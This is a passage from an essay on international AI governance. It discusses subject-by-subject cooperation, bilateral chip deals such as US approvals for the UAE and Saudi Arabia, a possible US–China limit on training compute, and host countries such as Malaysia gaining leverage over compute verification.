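Countries could also cooperate one subject at a time. In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding recommend starting with farming, education, health care, the environment and cybersecurity. They analysed 714 documents that the UN, the WTO, the OECD and NATO published between 2016 and March 2024, partly with ChatGPT, and found that the four organisations' approaches mostly complement each other. This is encouraging for practical projects, but officials can write compatible documents without their governments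 giving anything up, and China belongs to neither the OECD nor NATO. The leading countries might agree to share a crop disease model because they would give up very little, but for the same reason, sharing it wouldn't affect how fast they develop AI.

Bilateral deals are the quickest way to get chips. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia offered energy, land and large investments in the United States, and in November 2025 the US government approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips for a company in each country. The Democratic Republic of Congo signed a minerals partnership with the United States the following month. Malawi has much less to offer and would probably get a much worse deal. These deals reward countries for being useful to a leader, so they may widen the gaps among following countries even where they narrow the gap with the leader.

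A deal between the United States and China would matter most for the speed of frontier AI development. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both sides gave up little by making that promise, and it was hard to verify. They would give up much more under a limit on training compute, but only two governments would have to agree on the limit, and neither would have to accept a vote by a hundred others.

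Following countries would not take part in those talks, but the leaders would later need help from some of them. Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia and American companies have data centres all over the world, so neither side could check the other's total computing power without the host countries' cooperation. Malaysia could refuse to let inspectors into its data centres until the two leaders guaranteed it, and perhaps its poorer neighbours, a minimum supply of chips.
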